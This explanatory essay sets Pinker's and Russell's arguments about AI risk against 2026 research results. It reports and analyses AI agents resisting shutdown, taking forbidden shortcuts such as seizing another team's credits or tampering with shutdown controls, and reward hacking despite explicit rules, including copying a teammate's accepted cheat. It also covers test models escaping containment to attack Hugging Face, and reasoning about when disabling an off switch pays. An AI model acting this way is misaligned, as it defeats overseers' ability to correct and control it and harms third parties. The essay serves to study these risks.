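All of these 2026 results come from tasks on a computer, so claims about physical work need separate evidence. Pinker wrote in 2018 that driving a car is an easier engineering problem than unloading a dishwasher, and computer-based tests can't show that he was wrong about how hard it is to unload a dishwasher.

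## Whether a superhuman machine would pursue dangerous goals

Broad ability doesn't determine how a machine will use it. Pinker and Russell disagree about how a broadly capable machine would behave, though both start from David Hume. Hume argued in the eighteenth century that people can use reason to work out how to get what they want, but not to decide what to want. In the Future of Life Institute debate, Pinker described the orthogonality thesis as a "fancy-schmancy way of referring to Hume's distinction". Russell, who also credits Hume, writes that a self-driving car will accept any address as its destination, and that making it a better driver won't cause it to start refusing addresses divisible by 17.

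Pinker concludes, as in his jet plane comparison, that a very capable machine would not necessarily seek power. Russell concludes that such a machine won't acquire good goals just by being capable, so people have to supply them. Both conclusions follow from Hume's view that reason alone doesn't determine goals, but neither establishes how much harm a slightly wrong goal could do.

### What an objective leaves out

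Russell calls the usual way of building AI, in which people give a machine a fixed objective and the machine optimizes it, the "standard model". He objects that people never manage to write down everything they care about. Suppose a machine divides 100 hours of work between making goods and cleaning up, and its objective counts only the goods. It will spend all 100 hours on goods because every hour of cleaning would take an hour from production, not because it is hostile to cleanliness. If the owner's satisfaction is the hours spent on goods multiplied by the hours spent cleaning, the machine's plan gives 100 × 0 = 0, while an even split would give 50 × 50 = 2,500.

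Pinker replies that nobody designs machines this way. Car designers add brakes, a muffler and a catalytic converter as well as making the car fast. He thinks the frightening stories depend on engineers foolish enough to give an untested system a single vague goal and control of the planet's infrastructure. They also depend on a foolish machine, because pursuing one goal regardless of side effects is not intelligent.

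Russell calls the contrast between one goal and many a red herring. A machine that weighs speed against cost and comfort still combines them into one ranking of possible futures, and anything its designers forgot has a weight of zero. He says nobody listing human values would think to include the color of the sky, but plenty of people would be upset if a machine turned it orange with pink stripes.

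Russell's reply is mathematically correct, but it doesn't show that the omissions will be disastrous, and he grants that adding more goals reduces the risk. It is harder to say how much testing would help. Russell recalled that Intel tested its Pentium chip on billions of arithmetic examples and still missed a bug, and an arithmetic chip is much easier to check than a machine acting in the world. He also described an exchange with Yann LeCun, who had said that only extremely stupid people would put an incorrect objective into a powerful system and deploy it globally. When Russell asked about optimizing for clicks, LeCun answered that Facebook had stopped doing that years ago because it was the incorrect objective. The exchange supports Russell's view that clever engineers make this mistake, but it also supports Pinker's view that they can correct it afterwards.

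Grace raises a better objection than Pinker's. Russell's argument about forgotten items applies when people write out a list of values, but a machine that learned values from examples might make only small errors. Image generators that have learned from thousands of photographs, for instance, almost never leave the nose off a face, as a child drawing from memory might. Small errors in values might be tolerable, since people's values already differ from one another's.

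But a machine can understand what people value without pursuing it. The roboticist Rodney Brooks has argued that no program could be smart enough to subvert human society without understanding the problems it was causing. Russell answers that the program might fully understand those problems, but they would not affect its choices if its objective left them out.

### Staying switched on

An instrumental subgoal is something a machine pursues only because it helps achieve another objective. Russell's main example is staying switched on. Suppose a machine's plan will succeed as long as the machine stays on, but there is a 10% chance that someone will switch it off first. The plan then has a 90% chance of success. If the machine can remove the risk of shutdown without harming the plan, that chance rises to 100%, so a machine that maximizes its chance of success will remove the risk even if it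 has no fear of death.

The calculation depends on several conditions:

1. The machine has an objective about future events.
2. Its model of the world includes its own shutdown.
3. It can take actions that change the chance of shutdown.
4. Its objective gives no weight to people remaining able to stop it.

A calculator meets none of these conditions. It has no objective, so it cannot value the future or overlook the off switch. It represents numbers but not itself, and its calculations cannot control its battery. By contrast, a language model working as an agent on a company's computers has a task to finish, has learned what shutdown is from its training text, and may be able to run the commands that control the machine it runs on. Whether it meets the fourth condition depends on its training.

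Pinker notes that his iPhone takes no steps to stop him from dropping it into a toilet or letting the battery run down, but a phone fails the listed conditions for the same reasons a calculator does. His other counterexample is the bee, which dies when it stings because it evolved to protect the colony rather than itself. That does refute the claim that every goal-seeking system must preserve itself. But Russell needs only the weaker claim that a machine will avoid shutdown when shutdown would hurt its objective, and the bee is consistent with that because its death serves the colony. The bee can also hurt people even though it doesn't preserve itself.

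The subgoal can disappear when these conditions don't hold. If the objective subtracts 0.2 for losing the off switch, disabling the switch yields 0.8 instead of 1, so the machine does better by leaving it alone. A short time horizon also makes the subgoal less likely. Grace points out that someone who cares only about winning their current timed chess game shouldn't spend the time accumulating money to invest in better chess-playing.

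A machine's attempt to disable its off switch might fail. Suppose the machine has a 90% chance of achieving its objective if it leaves the switch alone, and is certain to achieve it if it disables the switch undetected. If an attempt has a 30% chance of alerting the operators, who would then shut the machine down, trying lowers its chance of success to 70%, so it leaves the switch alone. If greater skill cuts that risk to 5%, trying raises the chance of success to 95%, so the machine resists even though its objective hasn't changed. Good behavior from a weak machine is therefore limited evidence of how a stronger one would behave.

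Philosophers have asked whether the argument extends from staying on to seeking power in general. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) treats power as the ability to bring about a wide range of results, and asks what we could predict about a machine's choices without knowing its goals. Suppose one path leads only to outcome A, and another leads to a later choice between B and C. If each outcome is equally likely to be the machine's favorite, there is a two-in-three chance that it should take the second path. Shutdown resembles the first path, because a machine that is off has no choices left.

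Many real options can't be compared so easily. Suppose a machine faces four possible outcomes and must choose between two kinds of power. The first lets it rule out any one outcome and leaves the other three equally likely. The second lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/2 and leaves the rest at 1/6 each. If the machine likes three of the four outcomes, its chance of getting one it likes is 1 with the first kind and 5/6 with the second. If it likes only one, its chance is 1/3 with the first and 1/2 with the second. Nobody can predict which kind it would choose without knowing something about its goals.

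Tarsney concludes that the idea of power as a common subgoal contains some truth but may not predict much. He makes an exception for machines with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, which would be attractive under almost any goal. Two other philosophers he discusses are more skeptical. Gallow denies that power is among the widely useful subgoals, and Thorstad thinks the existing theorems give little support to fears of catastrophe. Where rivals and governments can resist, seeking power has drawbacks, so the argument from subgoals is weaker.

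### What current agents do

Researchers can now test some of this on real systems. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measured how fully models used their abilities to reach a goal they had been given. In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using measurements that were slightly unreliable and that it could repeat. The score is

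(actual result − random result) / (result with full use of ability − random result)

A model would score 0.5 if it built a 16 cm tower when random choices would give 15 cm and full use of its skill would give 17 cm. Most of the eight models scored below 1. They measured each block less often when measuring was only one step in a larger task, and telling a model to "really go for it" helped only somewhat. These models did not pursue their goals relentlessly, but the newest of them dates from early 2025.

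In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) later studied both the behaviour and the internals of a language model moving through a grid toward a target. They found that the model had a rough internal map of its own position and the target's, and that its moves were broadly consistent with that map. The grid is a very simple environment, but a calculator has no comparable internal map.

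*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) reports the most direct test of instrumental subgoals. The researchers gave ten models seven office-like tasks, such as keeping a cloud service within its budget or finishing an analysis before its computer was due to shut down. Each task had an official procedure and a shortcut, such as taking another team's credits or tampering with the shutdown controls. The models took such shortcuts in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1%), and two Gemini models accounted for 57 of these.

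The researchers changed one feature of the test at a time. When the official procedure was open and the shortcut forbidden, models took the shortcut in 4 of 210 runs. When the official procedure could not work, they took it in 37 of 210. Telling them that success was critical had no effect. When policy permitted the shortcut, models used it 7.6 percentage points less often if it was useless for the task. This roughly fits Russell's argument, which predicts that the behavior depends on whether it helps with the task. The behavior is also rare, and Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no direct evidence of coherent planning against users. Given the same blocked budget task, the model GLM-5.1 took 500 credits from another team, while GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the job unfinished.

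Rates are far higher for reward hacking, in which a system earns a good score by exploiting flaws in how people measure success. In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) asked seven agents to build statistical models that predict a number for each item. In one task, the same users or devices appeared in both the practice data and the public test, so an agent could look up an item's past results instead of learning to predict them. This raised the public score but failed on hidden data about new items. AI judges classified 57.1% of all runs as reward hacking.

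Half the runs included an explicit rule against such shortcuts, and the agents still took them in 54.0% of those runs. Without that rule, an agent told only to raise a score might fairly be said to have followed its instructions. Six of the seven agents also showed that they recognized the problem in at least 88% of the runs where they cheated. This bears on Brooks's argument, and on Grace's hope that learning what people value will be enough, because the agents could identify the improper method and still used it.

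Three models took part in both studies:

| Model | Shortcuts in *Instrumental Choices* | Reward hacking in *BAITBENCH* |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 76.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16.7% | 62.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 17.3% | 65.3% |

The model that behaved best of the three in the office behaved worst in the statistics exercise. Perhaps its training covered obvious misconduct, such as taking another team's money, better than subtle misuse of data. Results vary just as much in other tests, so a single percentage for how often AI cheats would mean very little. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) reports cheating rates from 0% to 13.9%, and *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) concludes that a model's tendency to cheat in one setting doesn't predict its behavior in another.

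An AI agent's behavior can also depend on what other agents do. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments in which 20,111 agents worked on programming problems that included a faulty test, which they could pass only by breaking the rules. Only 7% of agents cheated when working alone, but 94% did after seeing that a teammate's cheat had been accepted. Claude Opus 5.5, however, never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a teammate's accepted cheat. The other results are a problem for Pinker's advice to test a system thoroughly before giving it control over anything, because testing one agent by itself would have missed most of the cheating. Opus 5.5's results support him, since they suggest that engineers can train the tendency out of a model, at least for this kind of task.

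These agents used improper means to reach objectives that people had given them, rather than seeking power for its own sake. This is the behavior Russell worries about, though here it occurred on a scale where it did no damage.

### Three readings of one incident

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI models it was testing had escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, as Booth (2026) reported in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*.

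Jerry Kaplan, writing in Persuasion, was partly reassured because OpenAI's system didn't adopt goals of its own. OpenAI had turned off safeguards and set it a hacking task, and once free, it "finished its assigned task and dutifully reported its results." If somebody sets a machine a terrible task, Kaplan writes, people are at fault. Newport also blames people, but for recklessness. He compares the experiment to putting a fleet of experimental self-driving cars on the interstate, hoping one will avoid crashing long enough to win a navigation contest.

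Russell's earlier work suggests another reading of the incident, though this is an inference and not something he said about it. On this reading, the models' objective was to do well on the test, and it gave too little weight to leaving other companies alone. If so, Kaplan has described the danger accurately but is wrong to find it reassuring. Russell fears that machines will carry out their assigned tasks by means nobody wanted, and he never claimed that they would abandon those tasks.

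OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) discusses the event under headings that include misalignment, reward hacking and "Difficult tasks without a safe exit". The last heading resembles the blocked procedures in *Instrumental Choices*, where rule-breaking rose most sharply. Newport's charge of negligence could also be true. Better containment might have prevented the attack, but it would still be worth knowing why the AI carried it out. In 2020, Russell himself thought it not particularly plausible that superintelligent AI would destroy humanity, partly because he expected early warnings to lead people to fix the problem or restrict the technology.

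### Keeping AI closer to a calculator

If the trouble is machines' objectives, one answer is to build powerful machines that have none, or at least no freedom to act on them. Russell's comparison of weapons shows why a tool's dependence on people matters. He told Pinker that more than a hundred million Kalashnikov rifles are in private hands, but they can't start shooting on their own because each needs a person to carry it. An army fielding a million of them would need another ten million people to feed, train and transport the soldiers. A truckload of autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets themselves, would need almost nobody and could kill a million people. This danger comes from the weapons' owners, and it exists even if the machines do exactly as they are told. Pinker had just pointed out that ordinary weapons have killed people by the millions, and had suggested comparing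 that record with what smarter weapons would do. Russell saw some truth in this, but autonomy removes a real safeguard, which is the number of people an attack requires.

Pinker prefers "tools that solve specific problems" to general goal-driven systems. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, an engineer known for early work on nanotechnology, similarly proposed that people could get very broad abilities from a large collection of AI services, each with a limited task, without building one agent that pursues its own long-term plans. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of deep learning, and his colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" that would explain observations and estimate probabilities but not act to change the world. It could also check an agent's proposed actions and block those it judged too likely to cause harm.

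In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the writer Gwern Branwen had already argued against relying on such designs. A tool that recommends actions has to wait for a person to approve each one, so a competitor who lets the machine act will be faster and cheaper. Agents may also become more capable, since they can choose what to investigate and learn from the results. Tarsney also expects people to choose to build agents, because agents can replace human labor.

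Grace doubts that these pressures all push in the same direction. Employers often prefer staff who follow rules to staff who advance the company's success in unforeseen ways, and customers may want the same from machines. A machine could tidy a house by following a huge number of if-then rules, without searching for new ways to keep houses tidy or to improve its own planning. If such limited systems do most of what buyers want, firms will have less reason to build more advanced ones.

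In 2022 Grace described what the world might look like if this kind of skepticism were right. Demand would be mostly for systems that turn an input into an output, like the text and image generators of the time, and few systems would try to bring about results in the world. That hasn't happened. Companies now sell agents for programming and research, so Gwern's forecast has been more accurate so far. Bengio's checking system is compatible with this trend because it lets firms keep their agents, and so is Russell's remedy. Russell wants machines that are uncertain about what people want, so that they don't treat any stated objective as final. He admits, though, that such a machine might learn to change people's preferences instead of satisfying them.

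An experiment could test Pinker's and Russell's predictions about goals. Researchers would give capable agents long tasks in which disabling a shutdown control would help, forbid them to touch it, and vary the chance that an attempt would succeed. If Pinker is right about well-designed machines, the agents should leave the control alone even when interfering would almost certainly work. If they leave it alone only when an attempt is likely to fail, their good behavior depends on their weakness, as in the calculation with the 30% and 5% risks. The tests would have to include teams of agents and cases where official procedures are blocked, because both have changed the results so much in tests so far.

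To test the argument over tools, someone would instead have to give the same work to agents and to equally capable systems that only advise, with people choosing every action, and compare the cost, speed and quality of the results. If the difference were small, firms could realistically choose the safer design voluntarily. If the agents did much better, probably only laws or liability for damage would keep firms from using them.
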